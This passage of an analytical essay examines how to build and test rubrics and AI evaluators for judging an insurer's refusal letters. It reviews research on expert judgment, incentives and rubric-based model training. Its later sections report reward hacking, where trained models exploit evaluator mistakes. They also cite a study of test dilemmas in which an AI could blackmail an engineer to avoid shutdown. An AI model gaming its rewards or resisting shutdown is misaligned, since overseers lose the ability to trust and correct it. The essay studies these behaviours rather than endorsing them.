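The insurer will usually have one editor judge each letter, so the second row is the better guide to what it could expect. With a single judge, choosing had an advantage of 12.7 percentage points (95% interval 6.7 to 18.6).

### Testing the finding

Harvey's lawyers had not written their rubrics to measure the six qualities that Yang and colleagues varied, but the two overlapped. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of them (80%) matched one of the six qualities. Most of the 67 concerned completeness, however, so the rubrics may have hardly measured nuance or judgment. A rubric written for those qualities might have done better.

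The scores on individual criteria support this explanation. When the researchers compared answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers earned more points than intermediate ones in 14.1% of comparisons and fewer in 10.5%. Presumably both answers often mentioned the required provision, and the rubric gave no extra credit for discussing it well. Changing the criteria's weights can't help much when both answers earn the same points on most of them.

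When GPT-5.4 used the rubrics, deductions caused part of the problem. Before deductions, intermediate, good and excellent answers earned an average of 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points, which is the right order. But they lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points in deductions, leaving totals of 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Without deductions, the share of tasks in which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones rose from 37% to 83%. The rubrics had captured some of the difference in quality, but the deductions canceled it out. Removing deductions from the lawyers' scores had little effect.

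Length is a more serious problem. The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so someone who always chose the longer answer would have recovered the intended order almost perfectly. To see how much length had influenced the lawyers, the researchers had Claude rewrite the weaker answer in some pairs to make it the longer one. Twelve of the original lawyers then judged 300 of these pairs. They had chosen the excellent answer 70.3% of the time before the rewriting, and chose it 43.7% afterwards.

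Yang and colleagues estimate the effect of length by assuming that it helped the excellent answer at first and hurt it equally later. If L is the effect of length and Q the effect of everything else, in percentage points, then

50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, with an interval from roughly 44% to 94%. The estimate assumes that the rewriting changed only length. But the longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers had good reason to prefer them.

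With length balanced, the same model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57.0% of the time, not far above the 54.2% for rubric scores. This isn't a fair comparison either, because the 300 pairs weren't a random sample and nobody scored the rewritten answers with the rubrics. But it suggests that the real advantage of choosing could be much smaller than it appears in the first table.

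Length also makes the AI results hard to interpret. All eight models tested did better by choosing than by scoring. Claude Opus 4.8 put 46.5% of pairs in the intended order when it used the rubrics and 89.0% when it chose, which seems much better than the lawyers' choices. A preference for long answers would also produce the higher figure, as would an ability to recognize what another Claude model had meant by "excellent".

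Choosing between two answers helped the most senior lawyers least. Lawyers with four to seven years of experience put 74.3% of pairs in the intended order by choosing, 18.7 points more than with the rubrics. Those with at least 20 years managed 55.7%, a gain of only 5.0 points, the smallest of any group. If choosing worked better because it draws on knowledge that lawyers gain over a career and can't write down, it should have helped senior lawyers most. Yang and colleagues suggest that comparing two answers may be easier than scoring one, which would help juniors too. The senior lawyers may also have had a different idea of excellence from Claude's, such as a preference for shorter memos. In that case, the intended order was a poor standard for judging their choices.

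JudgmentBench is good evidence that a rubric written by experts can miss differences that other experts notice, but much weaker evidence that what the rubric misses is tacit expertise.

### What teachers do with preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that similar gaps are inherent when teachers grade open-ended work against a fixed list of criteria. Any list is a sample from a larger pool of possible criteria, so some work will have merits or faults that the list doesn't cover. Sadler once collected more than 50 criteria for written work from published lists, while a typical rubric has 6 to 12.

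University teachers told Sadler that the total of the points for each criterion sometimes differs from their overall impression. An essay may seem brilliant without excelling on every criterion, or do well on all of them and still be mediocre. Some teachers accept the total. Others decide on the grade they think is right and adjust the points to match. Sometimes a teacher knows exactly which quality the list lacks but can't openly use it, because the students were promised that only the listed criteria would count. That quality then affects the grade without appearing on the form.

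A missing criterion can lead to false labels in a gold set. If an editor thinks a letter is cold but the rubric has no criterion for that, she may mark it down for jargon instead. Her overall verdict is still right, but an evaluator tuned on the false jargon label will learn to flag jargon in cold letters. The company can prevent much of this by recording the overall verdict separately and giving editors a space for "another reason".

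Sadler also reports that teachers often agree on a grade while differing widely about the separate criteria. Nagar and colleagues' physicians showed the reverse pattern, so agreement at one level doesn't establish agreement at the other. Sadler relied on conversations with teachers and didn't measure how often these problems occur. The argument also doesn't apply to work whose quality consists entirely of measurable properties, such as a program's speed and accuracy. Only some of a refusal letter's qualities are like this, so the list can fully cover whether the appeal deadline is correct but not how the letter sounds.

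Some education researchers turned to comparative judgment to avoid these problems. According to Yang and colleagues' review of this work, both rubrics and comparisons can produce high agreement between markers. But markers may agree because they all respond to something superficial, such as length.

Comparison can also lose much of its speed advantage when ranking many pieces of work. In a 2019 analysis of 49 assessments, Sophie Verhavert and colleagues found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per piece. Thirty letters would need 150 to 210 comparisons, since each one involves two letters. At the lawyers' pace, that is about five to seven hours. In JudgmentBench, lawyers who scored the same answer with a rubric had an agreement of 0.442. If that is the reliability of a single score, averaging three scores per letter would also give about 0.70 and take about seven hours.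 This estimate combines very different kinds of work, but it suggests that the company shouldn't count on halving its editors' time.

Benchmarks built on rubrics can hide how hard it is to write some norms down, because their creators choose work that suits rubrics. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) includes a task only if experts could write a well-defined rubric for it. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that success on these tasks is weak evidence of success with norms that are hard to define. Most of the gains in *Feedback-to-Rubrics* came from these tasks, so the same caution applies to them.

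### When giving reasons changes the verdict

Explaining a judgment may make it worse. This would be more troubling than omitting a criterion, which leaves the editor's own judgment intact. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students rate five strawberry jams. Half first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university subject. Ratings from students who hadn't analyzed the jams correlated with experts' ratings at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had.

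A second experiment, closer to using a rubric, compared 243 students' preferences for college courses with expert opinion. Some students analyzed their reasons, and others rated every attribute of every course. *Thinking Too Much* concludes that analyzing reasons can draw attention to poor criteria, while rating many attributes can make people "discriminate less between the different alternatives". An editor who fills in twelve criteria might likewise give every letter a middling score.

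Agreement with experts isn't the only test of a preference, since a student may sensibly like a jam that experts don't. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) looked instead at whether people were happy with their own choices. Forty-three female students rated five posters and took one home. Two posters showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope. Of the 21 students who hadn't given reasons, 20 chose a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

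Wilson and colleagues argue that people can't always tell why they like something, so they give whatever reasons are easy to put into words. If those reasons favor a different choice, people follow them for a while, then return to their old preference. An editor might similarly talk herself into rejecting a good letter because its long second sentence is easy to criticize.

But editors may be less vulnerable than students. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which analyzing reasons changed the political attitudes of people who knew little about politics, but not of those who knew a lot. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* also points out a weakness in the jam experiment. Most participants tasted all five jams before explaining any of their reactions, so they may have forgotten some of what they tasted. Five people in an early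 version gave their reasons after each jam, and their ratings were closer to the experts', but five people are too few to prove much. Neither the jam nor the poster experiment seems to have been directly replicated.

A related effect, verbal overshadowing, has been tested on a much larger scale. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. According to *Registered Replication Report* (2014), those who had described the robber were 25% worse at identifying him in a lineup. Later studies suggested the real effect might be much smaller.

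Thirty-one laboratories, including Zwaan's (2014, *Verbal overshadowing*), repeated the experiment. The protocol accidentally put the description before an unrelated task instead of after it, so the laboratories ran a second round in the intended order. *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya and colleagues, 2014) found that people who gave a description straight after the video were 4% less likely to pick the robber, while those who gave it 20 minutes later, just before the lineup, were 16% less likely. Schooler (2014) considers this unequivocal support for the effect and thinks timing may explain some earlier failures to replicate it.

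The effect is real, but it concerns memory for a face. An editor can reread the letter after giving her reasons, so the harm is probably smaller in her case.

People can know more about their own judgments than these experiments suggest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes to rent or films to watch. Each option varied on nine attributes, such as a home's size or a film's plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights inferred from their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Many people had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding them lowered the correlations only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

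These results complicate the older finding that people overestimate the weight they give to minor features. Morris and colleagues say that studies from the 1970s and 1980s wrongly assumed that everyone adds up weighted attributes, whereas only 40% of their own participants did. But their participants had an easier task than an editor has, because the researchers supplied the list of attributes. An editor may accurately say how much an early decision matters to her, yet never think to mention that a letter changes tone halfway through.

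### The case for explicit rules

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend, with those of statistical formulas. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well. Clinicians objected that a formula couldn't take account of the whole person, but Meehl argued that their fuller view didn't make their predictions more accurate.

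Later researchers built formulas from the experts' own judgments. Lewis Goldberg (1970) studied 29 clinical psychologists who had used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. As in policy capturing, Goldberg found the weights that best reproduced each psychologist's judgments. The resulting models predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists had, with an average correlation of 0.31 against 0.28.

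Robyn Dawes found that even the weights may not matter much. In Goldberg's data, counting every test score equally gave a correlation of 0.34, better than either the psychologists or the models of them. Dawes reported the same pattern for predictions of students' grades and graduate students' performance. Simple addition can beat an expert who weighs features case by case, but someone still has to choose the relevant features and know whether each is good or bad.

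A copy can do better than the original because it applies the same policy every time, whereas a person is sometimes tired or influenced by the previous case. The relationship is

r_expert = R × r_model + √(1 − R²) × r_rest

Here r_expert is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the true outcome, r_model is the same correlation for the model's predictions, and R is the correlation between the judgments and the predictions. The last term, r_rest, is the correlation between the true outcome and the part of the expert's judgments that the model can't reproduce.

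Suppose R is 0.8 and r_model is 0.50. If the part of the expert's judgment that the model doesn't explain is pure noise, r_rest is zero and the expert scores 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is lower than the model's 0.50. If that part contains real knowledge and r_rest is 0.30, the expert scores 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.58, which is higher than the model's score. The two scores are equal when r_rest is about 0.17. The dispute over written norms is largely about the size of r_rest. Polanyi's argument implies that the unexplained part of experts' judgments contains knowledge, but for Goldberg's psychologists it seems to have been mostly noise.

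Later reviews mostly support Meehl. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies and people in 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) reviewed hiring and admissions decisions in which people and formulas used the same information about applicants. Formulas predicted job performance over 50% better than people did.

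An organization's editors can also inspect and correct an explicit rule, and its writers can learn from it. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about rubrics, noting that a choice between two answers doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected one. A rubric that ranks letters slightly less well than the editors do may still be worth having if it shows writers what to fix.

### When to expect each result

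The formulas in these studies predicted outcomes that didn't depend on the expert's opinion, such as a new offense. An insurer has no such outcome for tone, because its norm is whatever the editors would accept on reflection. The insurer can test the rubric against the considered judgment of several editors, but it can't use Meehl's result to claim that the rubric is more accurate than all of them.

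The formulas also combined features that people had already identified. Dawes thought experts were much better at choosing and recording the relevant information than at combining it. The rubrics in JudgmentBench seem to have failed mainly at choosing and recording that information, since most of their criteria didn't distinguish between the answers at all. Experts may therefore notice more than a rubric includes, even if a formula makes better use of what they notice. For example, an editor could judge whether each letter sounds considerate, and a program could combine that judgment with the rest.

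How the rule was made also matters. Goldberg fitted the models to hundreds of judgments by each psychologist, while the rubrics in JudgmentBench came from lawyers who wrote down in advance what an answer should contain. A rubric that the insurer has repeatedly tested against its editors' choices should behave more like Goldberg's models. Judging by the lawyers, the editors' choices probably contain plenty of inconsistency for the rubric to remove. Each lawyer's choice matched the majority choice of the other lawyers only 66.2% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers.

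| Question about the judgment | An explicit rule should do well | Experts should do better unaided |
|---|---|---|
| Can events prove it right or wrong? | Customers can or can't find the appeal deadline | Only editors can say whether the letter sounds right |
| Are the relevant features already named? | The number of apologies | The way the letter moves from sympathy to refusal |
| Do experts repeat their own verdicts? | Often not | Nearly always |
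| Can one unusual fact decide the case? | Rarely | The customer's house burned down yesterday |

The last row is a version of Meehl's own exception. A formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Experts do worse when they override the formula because of facts that make no difference.

### Three losses and how to find them

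When a rubric does worse than the editors, the company needs to know which of three problems is the cause, because each needs a different fix.

To find out what a rubric has missed, an analyst can collect 20 pairs of letters that have the same rubric score and about the same length, then ask three editors, separately and without the rubric, which letter in each pair is better. If the rubric has captured everything the editors share, they should agree only by chance, with all three picking the same letter in about five pairs. If they do so in 14, they are responding to something that isn't in the rubric. The analyst then shows them those pairs again and asks why they chose as they did. The lengths need to match because otherwise the editors may only be agreeing that they prefer longer letters.

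Sadler proposes a demanding test of coverage that works well alongside this, which is to look for outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion and poor work that does. The analyst has already produced an example of the second kind, the rude letter that met all five criteria. To find examples of the first, editors can nominate the best refusal letters they have ever sent, and the analyst can check which ones the rubric would reject.

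Sometimes the rubric names a quality that the editors recognize, but nobody can grade it reliably. The analyst has two editors and the evaluator apply that criterion on its own to thirty letters, including some clear failures, and traces the mismatches as in any other test of the evaluator.

The company could have the evaluator compare each letter with a few approved examples, or leave such a criterion to a person, rather than drop it, as happened to many of the vague complaints about clinical notes. A criterion that is easy to grade can still be useless for ranking letters if they all get the same answer. That is fine for a blocker that catches rare disasters, but any other criterion with this problem is probably worded in a way that is too easy to satisfy.

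Using a rubric may harm an editor's own judgment. To test for this, the analyst splits forty letters at random into two groups of twenty. An editor judges one group as she normally would, and the other only after filling in the rubric and giving reasons. A month later, she judges all forty again without the rubric. In the poster study, that was roughly long enough for the effect of giving reasons to wear off. If she repeats 18 of her 20 ordinary verdicts but only 13 of the 20 she gave after using the rubric, the rubric may have harmed her judgment. With so few letters the difference could also be chance, so several editors should take part.

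Even a reliable difference wouldn't prove the rubric did harm. It may have led the editor to check a clause number she would normally have overlooked, in which case her verdict with the rubric was the better one. The analyst should check the changed verdicts against the claim files to see which rest on fact and which on taste. If the rubric mostly changed verdicts that rest on taste, editors should record an overall verdict before they see the criteria, and the company should use that verdict to test the evaluator.

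## What changes when people and models aim at the rubric

So far, the insurer has tested its rubric on letters by people who weren't trying to score well on it. That changes if the company ties bonuses to the evaluator's scores or trains a model to raise them. Handlers who stated the decision early may also have explained it carefully, which would have made the score a fair guide to both. A writer who is aiming for a high score can state the decision early and neglect the explanation.

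### Effort moves to what the rubric measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explained this problem by looking at how people divide their attention between tasks. They cite a dispute over paying teachers based on students' test scores, in which opponents feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking and concentrate on the basic skills tested.

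The following case uses invented numbers. Suppose a claims handler on a fixed salary is content to work eight hours a day and doesn't mind how much of that time goes to each part of the job. The handler spends m hours on what the rubric measures, such as stating the decision first, and u hours on what it misses, such as working out what this customer will find confusing. The day's letters are worth

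10 × √(m × u)

so they are worthless if the handler neglects either part completely. Working T hours, where T is more than eight, costs the handler (T − 8)²/2 in tiredness. The company then offers a bonus of 2 for each hour's worth of measured work.

| | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value of the letters | Cost of overtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 4 | 4 | 40 | 0 |
| Bonus of 2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

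Moving an hour from the unmeasured part to the measured part earns the handler 2 and takes no extra effort, so the handler moves every hour. The handler then works until the burden of more overtime would outweigh the bonus, which happens after ten hours. The company gets more effort, but the letters are worthless. Even a bonus of 0.1 would lead the handler to move every hour, so the best bonus in this case is zero.

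The result is this extreme because the unmeasured part is essential and the handler has no preference between the two parts. Real handlers usually care whether customers understand them. If they do some unmeasured work anyway, and the two parts compete only partly for their time, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula (ignoring risk) becomes

best bonus = value of an extra measured hour − (unmeasured hours it displaces × value of each)

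Suppose an extra measured hour is worth 4 and displaces half an hour of unmeasured work. If unmeasured work is worth 6 an hour, the best bonus is 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1. If it is worth 10 an hour, the best bonus is −1, so the company would do better to discourage the measured work. But if the measured work adds to the unmeasured work, as when checking the clause makes the explanation easier to write, the bonus should be higher than 4.

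Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the work that is easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. At the insurer, a program could insert the clause and the appeal instructions, which the company can check strictly, while handlers on a fixed salary write the explanation.

### Judgment that stays outside the rubric

Many firms keep part of their evaluation subjective. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy argue in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (1994) that this reduces the distortions caused by imperfect objective measures. They give the example of the food company H.J. Heinz, which paid division managers a bonus only if earnings had risen since the previous year. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services. If the bonus had not depended on earnings alone, a superior who knew this could have withheld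 it.

Subjective rewards depend on trust, because an employee can't easily prove in court that a boss's judgment was unfair. The firm keeps its promise only if breaking it would cost more than it saves. Baker and colleagues show that a sufficiently good objective measure can make subjective rewards unworkable, since the firm could break its promise and still manage well with that measure alone. In other cases the two kinds of measure support each other. The insurer could include an editor's overall verdict in each handler's appraisal, but this works only if handlers believe the editor will judge their letters honestly.

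Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that the objectives people give AI systems are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. Nobody can foresee every situation, spelling everything out takes too much work, and some things that matter are impossible to verify. In one example, a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward depends only on boxes. A person whose contract mentions only boxes would walk around the vase, knowing that law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract.

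Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a way to consult such outside norms. They don't think designers can simply copy the norms into the system, because the right action depends on context. Breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, but not if the vase is sacred. Their conclusion is a conjecture that predates current language models, which have learned a great deal about ordinary customs from text and would probably avoid breaking the vase. These models have had much less chance to learn how one insurer writes to bereaved customers.

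### Training models on rubrics

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same request and an AI evaluator scores them against a rubric. Training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on rubrics that people had written for each request. Its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, compared with 42.2% after training on an AI judge's overall scores. When corrected for length, however, the win rate was 28.2% before training and 28.0% after training with human rubrics, so most of the gain may have come from longer answers.

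In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined how training against a rubric goes wrong. They trained the same kind of model on medical and science questions with either a weak evaluator (GPT-4o mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), then had a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 check the results.

Some of the gains came from the evaluator's mistakes. At regular intervals, the researchers looked at criteria that the model had just begun to satisfy according to its evaluator. With the weak evaluator on medical questions, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger evaluator it stayed between 15% and 21%. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak evaluator in the same way. The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size, shown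 here with invented examples from the insurer:

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | What the evaluator wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the criterion is enough | 36.0% | Names the clause and explains how it applies | Only the clause |
| The evaluator fills in what is missing | 34.6% | States the appeal deadline | "Please appeal promptly" |
| The right topic is enough | 29.4% | Names evidence that could change the decision | "We always consider evidence" |

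A stronger evaluator made fewer of these mistakes but couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When a model was trained with the stronger evaluator, panel members who had the rubric preferred its answers on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but lower for conciseness (by 2.91 points), relevance (1.10), factual correctness (0.85) and overall quality (1.02).

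One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to checking facts or penalizing unwanted content. A model can meet many of the first kind by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. The insurer's rubric for voice has the opposite weakness. A letter that just said "No" would meet four of its six criteria, because it contains no praise, blame, jargon or repeated apologies. It would still fail the blockers on the clause and the appeal, which is a good reason to keep both criteria that require content and criteria that penalize it.

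Mahmoud and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline. They ran each training setup only once, and the panel may share some of the evaluators' blind spots. But other experiments found a similar problem. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a model to write fiction. Its training score rose steadily, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave evaluators known biases, which let them reproduce the problem reliably and identify when it began.

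### Revising the rubric during training

A company can try to break its rubric before training, as the FrontierCode team did, but training may still expose weaknesses that nobody thought of. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model never trains on quite the same rubric. But removing criteria at random can't reveal a fault that none of them covers.

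Rezaei and colleagues look for such faults in the model's new answers. Before each update, their method does the following:

1. The current model and an earlier version each write eight answers to a request.
2. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover.
3. It turns the useful differences into criteria with weights and merges duplicates.
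4. The evaluator scores the current model's answers with the old and new criteria together.

A chemistry rubric might reward an answer for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. If two answers say so, but one adds an irrelevant fact about solubility and the other usefully notes that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, the original rubric gives both full marks. Comparing the two answers can produce a criterion that separates them. Comparisons can also expose tricks such as self-praise, in which a model calls its own advice "the most relevant" and the evaluator accepts the claim.

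Adding these criteria raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 46.4% to 55.0%, but raised the length-corrected rate only from 28.0% to 30.4%. Criteria derived from single answers raised the uncorrected rate only to 48.1%, so comparing answers seems to help. A model decided which differences were improvements, but for a house style, an editor should decide.

*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changes less of the rubric. It replaces a criterion only when all eight of a model's current answers earn full marks on it, because the model can't learn which answer to imitate from a criterion on which they all score the same. In one case, eight scripts for a ghost story all contained the required elements, so the new criterion required the ending to explain the earlier clues. One script scored zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure but left the supernatural events unexplained.

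Tian and colleagues compared new criteria that reward a desired quality with ones that penalize an observed flaw:

| Training on video scripts | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 63.66 |
| Fixed rubric for each request | 71.98 |
| Replacements that reward qualities | 73.96 |
| A mixture of both | 74.63 |
| Replacements that penalize flaws | 75.80 |

GPT-5.4 wrote the new criteria and also gave the final scores, which could have favored the flaw-based method. But people also preferred that method's scripts. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced which. Three students judged each pair, and the majority favored the flaw-based method in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric in 13. The other nine were ties or unresolved.

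Motwani and colleagues change the target during training by introducing criteria one at a time. Every 100 training steps they add a criterion, which receives half the weight while the earlier ones share the rest. The evaluator compares answers with each other instead of scoring each one separately. In human comparisons, the trained model beat the original 70.5% of the time. The criteria come from an existing list, so this method, unlike the other two, doesn't search for missing ones.

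A criterion that no longer helps train the model may still be needed to check its work. If every letter now cites the right clause, the insurer can stop rewarding the model for citing it correctly, but should keep the blocker in case a later version gets the clause wrong.

### Training on reasons as well as cases

A model can also learn the examples in a test without learning what the test was meant to measure. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, encountered this at Anthropic while trying to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as one where an AI could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in three such dilemmas.

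| Training examples | Amount | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| The AI does the right thing in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI does the right thing and explains its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| The AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

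Training on examples that resembled the test could suppress the bad behavior on that test, but did not reduce it in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without removing much of it. The model trained on the advice examples, which looked quite different from the test, did best on a broader audit. Training on stories about AIs that behave well, or on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values Claude should have, also carried over to new situations.

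The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered. To produce the advice examples, Claude reviewed each draft answer against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without the rewriting, misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%. But the rewriting may have improved other things besides the reasoning. The researchers don't fully understand why some of their methods work, and they don't claim that these methods prevent a model from gaming its rewards.

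The study concerned how a model behaves, not how an AI evaluator applies a rubric, so it gives only indirect support for recording reasons beside criteria. If the insurer trains a model to write letters, it should include the editors' reasons in the examples. "Apologize at most once, because repeated apologies sound automatic" may help the model avoid other phrases that sound automatic, while the rule alone covers only apologies. The analyst can test whether reasons also help the evaluator by running the rubric with and without them on a type of letter that wasn't used to write the rubric, such as requests for missing documents.

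### When the evaluator changes the norm

An evaluator may also change what people regard as good writing. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied workplace email with a game in which players act as a human resources officer. In one scenario, the player must refuse a new employee a private office without dampening their enthusiasm. GPT-4o plays the recipient and uses a rubric for that scenario to judge whether the email achieved its goal.

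In a study of over 600 emails, those written by people passed 23.5% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen 3 and 54% for Kimi K2. The AI emails were mostly formal and empathetic, while the human ones varied more. Models made the human emails more formal and empathetic when rewriting them, and the rewrites often passed more frequently than emails written by people or models alone. GPT-4o still mostly preferred AI emails after a correction for length.

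Some of the human emails were curt or dismissive, partly because players grew annoyed after repeated failures, so preferring the AI versions isn't necessarily a mistake. But AI played both the recipient and the judge, so the pass rates don't show which emails a real employee would rather receive.

Nguyen and colleagues also compared ten AI judges. More capable models agreed with one another more, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.5, though that still leaves plenty of disagreement. They tended to favor tactful emails, whereas smaller models favored blunter ones, such as a refusal that reminded the employee of the higher salary in the new job. The researchers suggest that people may adapt their writing to what such models reward, but results from a game can't establish that any company's norms have changed.

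The insurer could still produce this effect by itself. Handlers use a model to polish their letters because polished letters pass. Editors see more of these letters, get used to the style and approve it, and the analyst adds the approved letters to the gold set. The next evaluator then treats the model's style as the company's own. Criteria drift could make this hard to notice, since each editor would sincerely endorse the new standard. The company may decide it likes the new style, but it should decide by comparing old and new letters. To do that, it needs an archive of letters from before the evaluator was introduced, with a note of which ones a model helped write.

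### Keeping the rubric current

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that people sometimes leave a contract incomplete on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more. A company can treat its rubric the same way if it plans the revisions from the start:

1. Name an owner, who rules on unclear cases, approves changes and has a deputy. The owner shouldn't be someone whose bonus depends on the scores.
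2. Each month, have an editor judge 30 random letters that passed the rubric, without seeing the rubric or the scores. Include a few rejected letters as well, to find good ones that the rubric turned away.
3. Twice a year, show editors 20 pairs of letters about similar claims, one from before the rubric and one recent. Match them for length and hide the dates. If scores have risen but editors prefer the older letters, writers have probably learned to satisfy the wording.
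4. Give every version of the rubric a date, and store the version and the evaluator's model with each score. Before changing either, score the same set of old letters under both versions. Otherwise a stricter rubric can look like worse writing.
5. Record every exception, with the letter, the reason and the person who allowed it. Several similar exceptions suggest that a criterion needs new wording.

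The monthly check needs a threshold because some disagreement is normal. Suppose editors usually reject one in ten of the letters that pass. In a sample of 30, they would reject seven or more by chance in about 3% of months. Seven rejections are therefore a reasonable signal to investigate, but four are not.

The owner should start elicitation again, at least in part, under any of these conditions:

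| Condition | Where to start |
|---|---|
| Editors reject seven of the 30 monthly letters | Ask what the rejected letters have in common |
| Scores rise but editors prefer older letters | Compare high-scoring letters in pairs and look for missing flaws |
| The owner allows the same exception three times | Interview the people who asked for it |
| A new law, product or type of customer appears | Collect new letters and interview the people who handle them |
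| Handlers start using a different model to write letters | Have editors grade a random sample of its output |
| A senior editor leaves or the company changes its style | Have the remaining editors judge the same letters separately |

Some of these take only an hour's work. If the appeal deadline changes, the analyst can ask the legal department for the new one and update one fact in the reference material. But if editors now prefer the older letters, the analyst needs new interviews and new graded examples.
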